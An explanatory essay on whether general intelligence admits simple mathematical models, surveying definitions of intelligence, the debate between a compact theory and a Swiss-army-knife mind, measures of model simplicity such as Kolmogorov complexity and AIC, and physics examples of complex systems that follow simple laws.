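# Simple Mathematical Models of General Intelligence: Simplicity, Description and Explanation

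## What a simple model of general intelligence claims

General intelligence is the ability to learn and to reach goals across many kinds of task and environment. People have a good deal of it, while a pocket calculator has none, even though it does arithmetic far better than any person. For more than a century, psychologists, computer scientists and physicists have proposed short formulas and single principles as models of general intelligence. Some of these models are about human brains, some are about machines, and some are about any agent, meaning anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Critics doubt that anything as complicated as a mind could have a short theory, and some also doubt that anyone would learn much from one.

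The definition above is close to one by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), they gathered about seventy earlier definitions and looked for common features. Most describe intelligence as something an agent displays in dealing with an environment, related to success at some goal and dependent on how well the agent adapts when goals and environments change. Legg and Hutter's own definition, which they later formalised in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), is "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." It doesn't mention learning, but they consider learning implied because the capacity to learn helps an agent succeed in many environments.

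Researchers only partly agree on this. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks the Legg and Hutter sentence among the closest things the field has to a consensus. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, found no consensus on any definition, and pointed out that the sentence joins two ideas which researchers often hold separately, skill at particular tasks and the capacity to adapt to new ones. For example, a program that plays one game at champion level has skill, while a child who learns any new card game in ten minutes has adaptability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against placing intelligence on a single scale, because they expect AI systems to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. So "general" describes a range of abilities, and the idea that one quantity or principle lies behind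 them is a further claim.

A model is a mathematical or computational stand-in for some target system, which people use to describe, predict or explain that system. Take a cup of coffee that starts at 90°C in a room at 20°C. The usual model supposes that the gap between coffee and room shrinks by the same fraction every minute:

T(t) = T_room + (T_start − T_room) × e^(−kt)

Here T(t) is the temperature after t minutes, and k sets how fast this particular cup cools. The formula doesn't give the value of k, so someone has to measure the coffee's temperature to find it. If the coffee is at 60°C after ten minutes, k is about 0.056 per minute, and the formula then gives about 43°C at twenty minutes. The coffee model has one free parameter, k, which is a number people set by fitting the model to data.

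The cup also holds several million billion billion molecules, and the formula includes none of them. Someone who only wants to know when to drink the coffee doesn't need them. The philosophers Stein and Raidl (2026) argue more generally, in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, that which states of a target system count as relevant depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Anyone who models intelligence also has to choose what to explain, and a fair amount of the disagreement over whether a simple model is possible seems to come from people choosing differently.

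### Compact theory or Swiss army knife

*How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) gave the argument a name, the "intelligibility of intelligence". Intelligibility is a matter of degree. It is high if a few simple principles, like those of physics, are enough to yield efficient algorithms for general intelligence, and low if any such algorithm has to be a collection of separate tricks for different problems. The algorithms must be efficient because a method that would work only on an infinitely fast computer does not settle the question.

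Salamon and colleagues chose John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, to represent the physics-like end of the scale. He had joked that human-level AI might need "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the project coming after the conceptual breakthroughs. (Guillén Torres's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* dates a slightly different version of the remark to 1978.) They took him to mean that a compact theory, comparable to special relativity, could express what matters in human-level intelligence, and that engineers could then apply it.

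That is a reasonable reading of the joke, though McCarthy's other writings fit it only loosely. In slides for a talk, McCarthy (2004) wrote that faster computers and bigger neural nets would not be enough and that the field most likely needed fundamental new ideas. Neural nets have since grown enormously and can do far more, but new ideas also went into them, so it is hard to judge whether he was right. On the same slides, he listed a "general theory of special tricks" among the things he wanted, which puts him at both ends of the scale. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) denied that intelligence is a single thing. He thought it involved many mechanisms, only some of which researchers understood.

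Salamon and colleagues put Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, at the opposite end. In *Beyond intuition and instinct blindness*, Cosmides and Tooby (1994) compared the mind to a Swiss army knife, which is useful in many situations because it has many blades, each good for one job. They argued against the idea that a few general-purpose processes with names like "learning" and "induction" account for most of what the mind does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology*, that idea had dominated both behaviourism and early AI.

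They argue partly on engineering grounds that natural selection keeps whichever design solves a problem better, and that a specialised design usually beats a general one, just as a corkscrew and a cup each do their own job better than the other could. They also argue that no single standard of success could guide a general-purpose process, because the qualities of a good mate have little in common with those of good food. They add that some useful facts can't be learned by any one individual. For example, certain plant toxins that a woman's liver handles easily can harm an embryo. She can't observe the connection, but selection over thousands of generations can build in an aversion to such foods.

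Cosmides and Tooby supported this claim partly by pointing to the AI of the time, which had trouble recognising a Coke can. AI no longer has that trouble, so this support is gone. The point about facts that no individual could learn does not depend on the state of AI. It shows that evolution must have supplied some content in advance, but not how much.

Cosmides and Tooby accept that people have general intelligence. In a later chapter, *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* (2002), they argue that humans have both dedicated intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems, and improvisational intelligence, which finds solutions to new ones. They call it a profound puzzle how improvisational intelligence is possible, and suggest that it may come from many specialised programs bundled inside a larger architecture that controls how information passes between them. The disagreement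 is therefore about what produces the general ability. If Cosmides and Tooby are right, a complete account of that ability would be roughly as long as the list of programs.

Salamon and colleagues asked how intelligible intelligence is because they wanted to forecast AI. If it is highly intelligible, they reasoned, human-level AI should arrive through a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning, and people might understand the result well enough to show that it is safe. If it is not, progress should be gradual and the resulting systems should be black boxes. They thought the evidence, some of it from animal evolution, modestly favoured intelligibility, but they called it extremely preliminary. The debate continues in *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which defends the view that intelligence is understandable in principle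 but compares today's AI to alchemy rather than chemistry.

### Four things a model could be about

AI research since 2010 does not clearly support either side. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built in their own knowledge of the subject, which helped for a while, but general methods of search and learning overtook this approach as computers grew faster. Sutton also concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and advised researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them. On this view, a simple method can produce a complex mind.

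A simple model of intelligence may be about any of four things, and success with one does not guarantee success with the others. It is therefore not enough to ask whether intelligence is simple.

A simple model of general intelligence may be about any of four things. The first is the full state of one brain at a given moment, meaning every cell, every connection and the strength of each connection. The second is behaviour, meaning what the brain's owner does, how well, and on which tasks. The third is the learning rule, which is the procedure by which the brain changes with experience, as opposed to what it has learned. The fourth is ideal reasoning, meaning how any agent ought to draw conclusions and choose actions, whether or not any real brain or machine works that way.

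Artificial neural networks show how much these can differ, because their builders can inspect every part of them. A network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects in photographs. Students understand those lines after a course. Once trained, the same network consists of millions of weights. Anyone can print them out, but Lillicrap and Kording write that nobody can say how the network tells a cat from a dog. The account of the learning rule is short enough for people to understand, while the complete account of the network's state is enormous and more or less unreadable.

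A short set of rules can describe some behaviour, but perhaps not all. Lillicrap and Kording note that tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, although people have written instruction books on the game for a very long time.

Because the code is so short, the complexity comes mostly from the training data. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) describes how a network can be specified compactly by its architecture, the objective it optimises and its learning algorithm, but notes that the dataset is not compact. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of an adult who knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them. These facts are neither innate nor implied by any principle. Lillicrap and Kording conjecture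 that the brain's rules of development and learning are, like a network's, far easier to understand than their results.

Even knowing a network's learning rule is not enough to understand what the rule will do. Stein and Raidl point out that a network's designers have full access to its learning process and still often cannot explain what happens during training. They attribute this to three features of the process: a small change in the starting weights can lead to a quite different result, each update affects later ones, and everything depends on the data.

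The contrast has become starker as models have grown. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) discusses a program of about 200 lines by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which trains and runs a small language model of the GPT type. Karpathy describes it as the complete algorithm, with everything else being efficiency. A fuller version of his, which takes raw text all the way to a working chat assistant, has about 8,000 lines according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and trains a model about as able as GPT-2, a well-known system of 2019, for $48. At the other extreme, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives the size of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as 2.8 trillion parameters. In the vocabulary of the coffee cup those are free parameters, since training sets them by fitting the model to data. (Neither of Karpathy's programs could produce Kimi K3 as it stands,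 so the comparison is a loose one.)

Ideal reasoning can also have a short description that doesn't explain how real minds work. Salamon and colleagues mention learning algorithms that fit in 100 lines of Python and that would, with unlimited data and computing power, predict at least as well as any other computable method. No one can run these algorithms as written, and they don't explain how brains reason with limited data and computing power.

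The two camps look less opposed once their targets are separated. A forum post, *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, restates their dispute as one between a single universal optimiser and an ensemble of narrow ones, and allows that a general system might generate the narrow ones as needed. In that case a short learning rule could produce a Swiss army knife of narrow optimisers, and both camps would be partly right. Cosmides and Tooby would still object that evolution supplied many of these optimisers in advance, but that is a smaller disagreement than the one Salamon and colleagues described.

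### The candidates

Five proposals recur in the literature, and they do not all describe the same thing. The general factor, or *g*, is a single number for each person, based on the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. Scaling laws are formulas that relate an AI model's error to its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. Universal induction is a rule for ideal prediction that includes every hypothesis a computer program could express and gives more weight to shorter programs. The hypothesis of causal entropic forces is that intelligent-looking behaviour arises when a system moves towards states that keep the greatest variety of futures open. The free-energy principle is that any system that maintains itself, including a brain, behaves as if it were minimising an upper limit on how surprising its sensory input is. None of the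 five is meant to describe the full state of a particular brain.

Some targets may have a simple description and others may not, depending partly on what counts as simple. Even if someone finds such a description, it may not explain anything. The cooling formula gives the coffee's temperature at twenty minutes, but it can't predict the effect of a lid, because k was estimated from thermometer readings and not derived from an account of how heat leaves the cup. If the backers of a formula say that it does explain its target, they need more evidence than a good fit, since anyone with enough free parameters can get one after the fact.

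## What makes a model simple

The cooling formula is simple in every usual sense. It fits on one line, has one free parameter, can be worked out on a pocket calculator, and is easy enough for a school pupil to follow. Models of intelligence are often simple in some senses but not in others. A researcher who calls such a model simple may mean that the equation is short, that it has few free parameters, that a short computer program can reproduce it (roughly, that its Kolmogorov complexity is low), that it takes little computation, or that people find it easy to understand.

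The length of the equation is the least reliable of these measures, because it depends on notation. Anyone can define a new symbol, say Ξ, to stand for everything a theory's equations require, and write the theory as Ξ = 0. *A simple model of scientific progress* (2016) prevents this by allowing only formulations that stay tied to measurable quantities, and defines the theory's complexity as the length of the shortest one.

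Counting free parameters can also mislead, though it seems more principled because each parameter gives a model another way to fit the data. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) distinguish models with few meaningful parts from models with little flexibility, which could fit only a few patterns of data. The two properties usually occur together because extra parts tend to add flexibility. Quantum electrodynamics, a physical theory of light and electrons, is an exception because it has many theoretical parts but makes extremely precise predictions.

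A larger model can take less computation to use than a smaller one. The Chemical Master Equation, which describes how the numbers of molecules in a reaction change at random, is compact but often very slow to solve. Dubova and colleagues mention a neural network that chemists can use to predict its solutions. The network is far more complicated than the equation but takes less computation to use.

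Ease of understanding depends on the reader as well as the model. Dubova and colleagues cite an experiment in which academic economists drew faulty conclusions from a linear regression with a single variable, one of the simplest statistical models, and did not notice their mistake. They also describe a model of working memory with thousands of simulated neurons, which is hard to follow neuron by neuron but makes sense to someone who thinks in terms of brain areas. *Algorithmic Simplicity and Relevance* (2012) makes this dependence explicit by measuring the shortest description a particular observer can achieve, given what they already know. People are astonished when a lottery draw comes out as 1–2–3–4–5–6 because it is much easier to describe than they expected, although it was as likely as any other draw.

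### The shortest program

Kolmogorov complexity removes the observer and puts a computer in their place. Compare the first million digits of π with a million digits from a ten-sided die. Both look patternless, but a program of a few lines can print the digits of π, while the shortest program for the die rolls will almost certainly have to contain the rolls themselves. In symbols, the Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is

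K_U(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Here U is a programming language that can express any program, U(p) is the output of the program p, and the length of p is the number of bits (zeros and ones) it contains. The formula picks out the shortest program that prints x and then stops.

A different language V will give a different number, but the difference has a limit. Someone who has a short program for x in V can turn it into a program in U by putting an interpreter in front of it, which is a piece of U code that runs V programs. So

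K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

where c is the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction with another constant. The important point is that c does not depend on x, so one interpreter serves for every object.

The constant matters less for larger objects. Suppose it is 100,000 bits, the length of the interpreter. If the shortest program for an enormous dataset is a billion bits long, changing the language alters that length by at most one part in ten thousand. But if the objects are two rival formulas with shortest programs of 300 and 400 bits, the constant is large enough to reverse their order. For example, a formula containing a sine is shorter in a language with a built-in sine function than in one without. Hutter (2010), in *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, concedes that the choice of machine "seriously hinders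 applications to 'small' problems". He considers finding a uniquely best machine the most important open problem in the study of algorithmic randomness. The dependence on the choice of machine is awkward for theories of intelligence, since most of the proposed formulas are short.

K is also hard to use in practice because no program can calculate it for every object. *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (Bennett, 2022) gives this as one of the main reasons for wanting a different measure. If such a program existed, a short program could use it to search for the first string with a complexity above a million bits and print it. The short program would then describe the string in far fewer than the million bits it supposedly needs, which is a contradiction. People can still find upper limits on K. For example, the complexity of a file is at most the combined size of its compressed version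 and the program that unpacks it.

### One parameter is always enough

In *One parameter is always enough* (2018), Steven Piantadosi, then at the University of Rochester, gave a formula with a single free parameter that can fit any list of numbers:

f_θ(x) = sin²( 2^(xτ) × arcsin √θ )

The free parameter, θ, lies between 0 and 1. The position in the list, x, takes the values 0, 1, 2 and so on, and τ is a whole number that the user fixes beforehand to set the precision. After the user rescales the data to between 0 and 1, some value of θ makes the curve pass as close as anyone likes to every point. According to Mother Jones' *How to Draw an Elephant Using Trigonometry* (2018), Piantadosi called the equation "not novel mathematically" and demonstrated it on a scatterplot shaped like an elephant. In *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, Boué (2019) used the same formula to reproduce a recording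 of a man saying "Hello world" and small colour pictures of 3,072 values each.

The trick is easiest to see in decimals. The measurements 0.62, 0.17 and 0.94 can be stored as a single number, 0.621794, by writing their digits one after another. The first two digits give the first measurement. Multiplying by 100 and dropping the whole-number part leaves 0.1794, which begins with the second measurement. Repeating this step leaves 0.94, the third. A single number could store three million measurements in the same way.

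Piantadosi's formula does this in binary. If θ = sin²(2πa), the formula becomes sin²(2π × 2^(xτ) × a), so a is the number that holds the data. Multiplying a by 2^τ moves its binary digits τ places to the left, just as multiplying by 100 moves decimal digits two places. The whole-number part doesn't need to be removed, because sine repeats after every full turn. The user stores each measurement y as arcsin(√y)/2π, and the sin² converts it back. Boué shows that the error at each point stays below π/2^(τ−1), which is about 0.025 when τ is 8.

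All the information is in the digits of θ. Boué calculates that a thousand data points at 8 bits each need about 8,000 bits, or 2,400 decimal digits, which is as much space as the original data took up. Nothing has been learned or compressed, so the formula cannot predict. When Boué stored 95 daily values of the S&P 500 share index in a parameter of about 230 digits, the formula reproduced those 95 days and then produced random values once the stored digits ran out.

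A short equation with one free parameter can therefore be as complicated as any dataset. A model with a thousand parameters that are each either 0 or 1 can be simpler, because those parameters hold at most 1,000 bits, an eighth of what Piantadosi's single parameter holds in Boué's example. A model's complexity depends on how much information its parameters contain, and Kolmogorov complexity counts this because the program has to include their values.

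The table compares four models on all five measures, with the values of fitted parameters counted as part of the program.

| Model | Equation or code | Free parameters | Shortest program | Computing cost | Ease of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling formula for one cup | One line | 1 | Very short | Trivial | Easy |
| Piantadosi's formula, for 1,000 patternless values | One line | 1 | About 8,000 bits | Arithmetic to 2,400 digits | The parameter means nothing to a reader |
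| Universal induction | A few lines | 0 | Short | More than any computer could supply | The rule is clear, but nobody can work out its predictions |
| Kimi K3 after training | Far shorter than its weights | 2.8 trillion | Unknown | High | Nobody can read the weights |

### Why simpler models often predict better

Suppose a seedling is 1 cm tall and grows exactly 2 cm a day. Someone measures it for five days with a ruler that is typically off by about 0.25 cm, and writes down 1.2, 2.7, 5.3, 6.8 and 9.1 cm for days 0 to 4. The best straight line through these points is

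height = 1.04 + 1.99 × day

It misses every point slightly, and its squared errors add up to 0.267. A quartic, which has five free parameters, can pass through all five points exactly, so it fits them better.

On day 5 the seedling is 11 cm tall. The line predicts 10.99 cm and the quartic predicts 18.2 cm. The quartic is flexible enough to fit the measurement errors as well as the plant's growth, and it magnifies those errors when extended past the data. Statisticians call this overfitting. It is so common that even the true form of a model can fit the data less well than other forms. Gallistel (2016), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle*, drew samples from an exponential distribution and fitted exponential, Weibull and normal distributions to them. The Weibull, which is more flexible and includes the exponential as a special case, fitted better than the exponential on every sample.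 The normal, which has the wrong shape, fitted better than the exponential on 98% of them.

The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to correct for this. He wanted to estimate a model's predictive accuracy, meaning how well, on average, the model will fit new data from the same source after someone has fitted it to the old data. Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, give his criterion as

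AIC = −2 log L + 2k

where k is the number of free parameters and L is the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data. Lower scores are better. The 2k is there because a model looks better on the data used to fit it than it will on new data, and the flattery grows with each parameter.

For the seedling, if the ruler's errors follow a normal curve, −2 log L is the sum of squared misses divided by 0.25², plus a constant that is the same for both models. Without the constant, the line scores 4.27 + 4 = 8.27 and the quartic scores 0 + 10 = 10, so the line's score is slightly better.

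Forster and Sober's *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994) uses this result to argue that data can support a choice between forms of curve through an estimate of predictive accuracy. Philosophers had usually said that the data alone could not settle this choice, and that it also required something like background theory or a taste for simplicity. The paper's argument does not assume that nature is simple. Even if the seedling's true growth curve had slight wiggles, a line fitted to five rough measurements could predict its growth better than a wigglier curve.

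How heavily to penalise parameters is less settled. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces the 2k in Akaike's criterion (AIC) with k log n, where n is the number of data points, so it penalises each parameter more heavily when there are eight or more points. Forster (2002), in *The new science of simplicity*, found that neither is best in all conditions. BIC does better when extra complexity brings the model hardly any closer to the truth, and AIC does better when the gain is large enough to outweigh the extra sensitivity to noise.

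The principle of minimum description length measures fit and complexity in the same currency. It recommends the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D given H)

which is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis plus the number needed to record the data D with its help. *Hodology* (2020) has an example with two hypotheses that shorten the record of each run of an experiment, one by about 2 bits and the other by about 16. If either took an extra 200 bits to state (a figure chosen only for illustration), the 2-bit hypothesis would break even after 100 runs and the 16-bit one would be ahead by the thirteenth. A complicated hypothesis can therefore become the best one as data accumulate, if it captures something real. Piantadosi's formula never breaks even on patternless data, because each new data point adds as many bits to θ as it would take to write the point down.

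AIC and BIC, by contrast, are easy to cheat. Someone could fit the quartic to the seedling data, fix its five coefficients at the fitted values, and present the result as a new model with no free parameters. Its AIC is 0, far better than the line's 8.27, and its forecast for day 5 is still 18.2 cm. Forster and Sober called this the sub-family problem. They answered that an estimate can be right on average and still be known to be wrong in a particular case, as when a coin toss decides whether 10 kg is added to or subtracted from a kitchen scale's reading. Fatollahi and Alishahi find that answer incomplete. They hold that trading fit against simplicity is reliable only if there is a reason, independent of the current data, to consider each model. A model made by fixing coefficients after the fit fails that test, but a theorist who had proposed the same quartic before anyone planted the seed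 would deserve a great deal of credit.

Many large neural networks have more parameters than data points and still predict well. Dubova and colleagues illustrate this with noisy data from a cubic curve. A straight line predicts badly because it can't bend to follow the curve, a cubic predicts well, and a polynomial of degree 20 overfits. A polynomial of degree 1,000 predicts well again. The usual explanation is that a thousand-degree polynomial can fit the points in countless ways, and common fitting procedures tend to produce a smooth one. The procedure therefore constrains the model in a way that a parameter count doesn't measure. According to Dubova and colleagues, how well such models predict in entirely new settings remains an open question.

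### Whether the truth tends to be simple

Overfitting supports the modest claim that flexible models need either more data or some hidden constraint. Hutter makes a stronger claim, that simple theories tend to predict better in situations that are related to earlier ones but different from them. He considers this a more important reason to like simple theories than their elegance or ease of calculation. He describes science as the application of Ockham's razor, the principle that one should not multiply entities without necessity. Legg and Hutter built this principle into their formal definition of intelligence, which gives more weight to simpler environments.

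The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the idea of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but reject giving simpler environments more weight. They say that people mean very different things by "simplicity", and they know of no solid basis for thinking that a simple hypothesis is more likely to be right than a complicated one, or that a simple environment is more likely to be the real one. They see simplicity and complexity together throughout nature, with particles making up galaxies and molecules making up mammals. They also ask why a scientist should choose one hypothesis instead of reporting what follows from each hypothesis that fits the evidence.

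Hutter can answer the complaint about vagueness with Kolmogorov complexity, which is exact once a language is fixed. This answer works well for large objects but much less well for short formulas, where the choice of language determines which formula counts as simpler. Universal induction keeps every hypothesis and weights them rather than settling on one.

A foundation for preferring simplicity is harder to give. Probabilities must add up to 1, so anyone who spreads belief over infinitely many hypotheses has to give the very long ones, on the whole, very little. This common reply doesn't establish that a 300-bit hypothesis is likelier than a 400-bit one. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, instead justifies simplicity by the guarantees theorists can prove about learning. When the class of hypotheses is simpler, they can prove a stronger guarantee that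 the learner will end up close to the best hypothesis in it. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the class contains a good hypothesis, and for that the learner has to rely on prior knowledge. Sterkenburg's later paper on regularization extends the argument to the trade-off between fit and simplicity. Dominitz and Manski quote the earlier argument in support of their own view because it does not depend on the truth being simple.

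Their objection is strongest for problems that more data of the same kind will not solve. The seedling is not such a problem, because a bad choice of curve shows up on day 5. Election polling is one. Dominitz and Manski note that recent American election polls commonly have response rates below 2%. The simplest assumption is that the people who didn't answer will vote like similar people who did. If that is wrong, polling ten times as many people at the same response rate will not reveal it, and the answer will rest on a preference for simplicity alone.

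Bennett raises a different objection in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024). He argues that simplicity is a property of form, meaning how a hypothesis is written, while generalisation depends on function, meaning what the hypothesis allows and forbids. If a language had a one-word name for every possible fact, every hypothesis could be stated in one word, and length would not help anyone choose between them. (This is the Ξ trick again, applied to everything at once.) Bennett's alternative is "weakness", the number of possible outcomes that a hypothesis leaves open. His 2022 paper explains the idea with chess. The record of one game, treated as a rule, applies only to that game, while the rule for how a bishop moves applies in every game and leaves a vast number of games possible. Among hypotheses that get the examples right, Bennett would choose the weakest, which is no more specific than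 it has to be.

Bennett reports proofs that choosing the weakest hypothesis gives the best chance of generalising, and experiments in which it raised the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500% compared with choosing the shortest. He accepts that simple hypotheses usually do better in practice, but attributes this to confounding. People who leave in an ambulance die more often than others because serious injury causes both the ambulance ride and the death. Similarly, he argues, natural selection and human designers favour vocabularies in which the most versatile constraints have short expressions, so shortness and success are correlated although neither causes the other. *A Syntactic Justification for Occam's Razor* reaches a related conclusion by counting hypotheses. Many differently worded hypotheses make the same predictions, the largest such group is the most probable, and that group happens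 to contain the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

Bennett's proofs assume that all tasks are equally likely, and Dominitz and Manski could ask him to justify that too. The number of outcomes a hypothesis leaves open also depends on the vocabulary, unless the vocabulary contains every fact, and no real brain or computer has such a vocabulary. So weakness does not entirely avoid the problem of depending on the choice of language. Still, if Bennett is right about the confounding, shortness is a useful sign in vocabularies that evolution or engineers have shaped for the job, though it is unreliable in a notation invented to make a theory look short.

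### Belief and convenience

Some reasons for preferring a simple model have nothing to do with whether it is right. Dubova and colleagues give the example of small decision trees that help doctors decide which victims to treat first at the scene of an accident. A doctor there needs something usable within seconds, and may reasonably choose the tree over a slower, more accurate model. That choice isn't evidence that the tree describes how injuries really work.

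A model that is easy to use can also mislead people. Dubova and colleagues describe an analysis of LEGO prices in which sets for older children appear more expensive, cheaper or no different in price, depending on whether the model includes variables such as the number and weight of the pieces. The model with age alone is the easiest to use, but someone who wants to know how age relates to price may need the others.

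Of the five measures, Kolmogorov complexity seems the most relevant to whether we should believe a model, because it counts the information a modeller could have used to copy the data. The number of free parameters is a rough substitute that works tolerably when each parameter needs only a few digits and nobody has tuned the model in advance. Equation length is an even rougher substitute. Ease of understanding and the amount of computation needed are mostly matters of convenience.

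The amount of computation a model needs is evidence about whether it is correct, though, when the model describes something with limited computing power. A brain has to recognise a face in well under a second, with neurons that fire at most a few hundred times per second. A model of face recognition that needs a billion sequential steps cannot literally describe how the brain does it, however short its equation. This objection would not apply to a model of ideal reasoning, which is not meant to describe what any brain can compute.

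## How complex systems can follow simple laws

A litre of air at room temperature holds about 25,000 billion billion molecules. A full description of its state would give the position and velocity of every one of them, and would be out of date almost at once. Yet one line relates the quantities that most people care about:

PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas and T the temperature above absolute zero, and R is a constant that is the same for every gas. Suppose someone seals a tin of air at 20°C, which is 293 degrees above absolute zero, and leaves it in the sun until it reaches 40°C. The volume and the amount of gas stay the same, so the pressure rises in proportion to the temperature, by 6.8%.

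People who hope for a simple theory of a brain or a trained AI system often have an example like a gas in mind. A gas has a short description because the motions of its molecules average out. Other complex systems have short descriptions because most of their parameters hardly affect what people measure, or because a short rule produced them. Each kind of short description leaves different questions unanswered.

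### Averages over many parts

The gas law is an example of coarse-graining, which replaces a system's many detailed variables with a few summary variables. Pressure summarises an enormous number of collisions between molecules and the walls of the container. The collisions all differ, but there are so many that their total effect hardly varies. In a box of 100 molecules, the number in the left half is typically about 10% away from 50. In a litre of air, the typical deviation is less than one part in a hundred billion. Coarse-graining works here because the molecules move almost independently, so their variations cancel.

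Coarse-graining can also make different systems indistinguishable. Suppose particles hop along a line of numbered sites, all starting at site 0. Under a walking rule, each particle moves one site left or right at every step, with equal probability. Under a jumping rule, each particle stays put three-quarters of the time and otherwise jumps two sites left or right. After one step, site 0 is empty under the walking rule and holds 75% of the particles under the jumping rule. After 100 steps, it holds 7.96% under the walking rule and 7.99% under the jumping rule. Both rules have an average hop of zero and an average squared hop of one, and after many steps almost nothing else about a rule affects where the particles are.

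The lost detail can't be recovered from the summary. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) point out in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* that you can't work out the bond angle of a water molecule by measuring how particles diffuse through water. You don't need the angle to predict the diffusion either. Similarly, you can't use the gas law to locate a molecule or to distinguish helium from nitrogen. The law also gives wrong answers for a gas so cold and dense that its molecules start to stick together.

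### One law for water and magnets

Physicists have found a stranger case, in which entirely different materials obey the same law. If someone heats water under enough pressure, the difference in density between liquid and steam shrinks, and at 374°C it vanishes. Just below that critical temperature, T_c, the difference is proportional to

(T_c − T)^0.326

so it falls by roughly half each time the temperature gets ten times closer to T_c. A magnet also has a critical temperature, at which it loses its magnetism. If its atoms can point only up or down, its magnetisation shrinks with the same exponent, 0.326. So does the difference in composition between two liquids that are about to mix completely. Physicists call this universality.

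The Ising model reproduces the shared behaviour. It is a grid of "spins", each either up or down, in which neighbours tend to agree and heat disrupts the agreement. To give a rough intuition for the connection with water, *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a commentary by a researcher in neural network theory, likens the liquid to spins that point up and the gas to spins that point down.

Averaging can't fully explain why complex systems follow simple laws, because near the critical temperature the random variations don't cancel. Patches of agreeing spins appear at every size. Machta and colleagues simulated a 64-by-64 grid of spins with 13 parameters, one for an outside magnetic field and the rest for how strongly spins in various positions affect each other. They then looked at only half of the sites, like the black squares of a chessboard, then at half of those, and so on. Two combinations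 of parameters kept their influence at every stage, while the influence of all the others shrank. One of the two measures how far the temperature is from its critical value, and the other is the strength of the field. A theory that gets those two right can therefore describe the system's large-scale behavior even if it is wrong about nearly everything else. This is why a grid of spins can also describe boiling water.

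The exponent doesn't give the critical temperature, which depends on the material. Universality also fails at small scales. Machta and colleagues note that the simplest Ising model describes even a magnet poorly at the scale of individual spins.

### Parameters that hardly matter

*Invariance before structure* (2026), a paper on neural networks, distinguishes coarse-graining, which compresses a system's states, from compressing its parameters. The second kind of compression occurs in what physicists call sloppy models, which may have dozens of adjustable numbers, though only a few combinations of them affect the model's behaviour much.

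Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, introduce the idea with a sum of decaying quantities. Take two radioactive substances whose combined signal after t hours is

y(t) = e^(−at) + e^(−bt)

and let both decay rates, a and b, be 1 per hour. Raising both by 25% changes the signal by as much as 8.2% of its starting value. Raising one by 25% and lowering the other by 20% never changes it by more than 0.8%, because a slower decay in one substance makes up for a faster decay in the other. The signal fixes the overall rate of decay quite well and says little about either substance. The well-determined combination is "stiff" and the other is "sloppy".

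The Fisher information matrix extends this comparison to any number of parameters. For a model that someone fits by least squares, its entries are

g_μν = Σ_i (∂y_i/∂θ_μ) × (∂y_i/∂θ_ν)

where y_i is the model's i-th prediction and the θs are its parameters. The eigenvectors of this matrix are combinations of parameters, and each has an eigenvalue, λ, that measures its influence. A small change of size δ in the combination moves the predictions by √λ × δ. If one eigenvalue is ten billion times smaller than another, the predictions are 100,000 times less sensitive to that combination, and measuring it takes ten billion times as much data.

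In many models, the eigenvalues are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each combination of parameters matters less than the one before by about the same factor. Transtrum and colleagues cite seventeen models from systems biology with this pattern, and others from physics. If each combination had a tenth of the influence of the one before, only two or three combinations would make a visible difference in a model with 48 parameters and measurements accurate to 1%. This is one reason counting free parameters can greatly overstate how flexible a model is.

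Sometimes researchers can remove the idle parameters. Transtrum and colleagues describe a model of how cells respond to a growth factor, with 29 differential equations and 48 parameters. The method finds the combination with the least influence and pushes it to an extreme, usually zero or infinity, until a parameter drops out. For instance, one reaction in the model runs at the rate

k[A][B] / (K + [A])

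where [A] and [B] are concentrations. If k and K both grow without limit while their ratio stays fixed, the rate becomes (k/K)[A][B], which has one parameter instead of two. Repeating the procedure left 6 equations and 12 parameters, and the smaller model fitted the same data and made the same predictions. One of its 12 parameters combines seven of the original ones.

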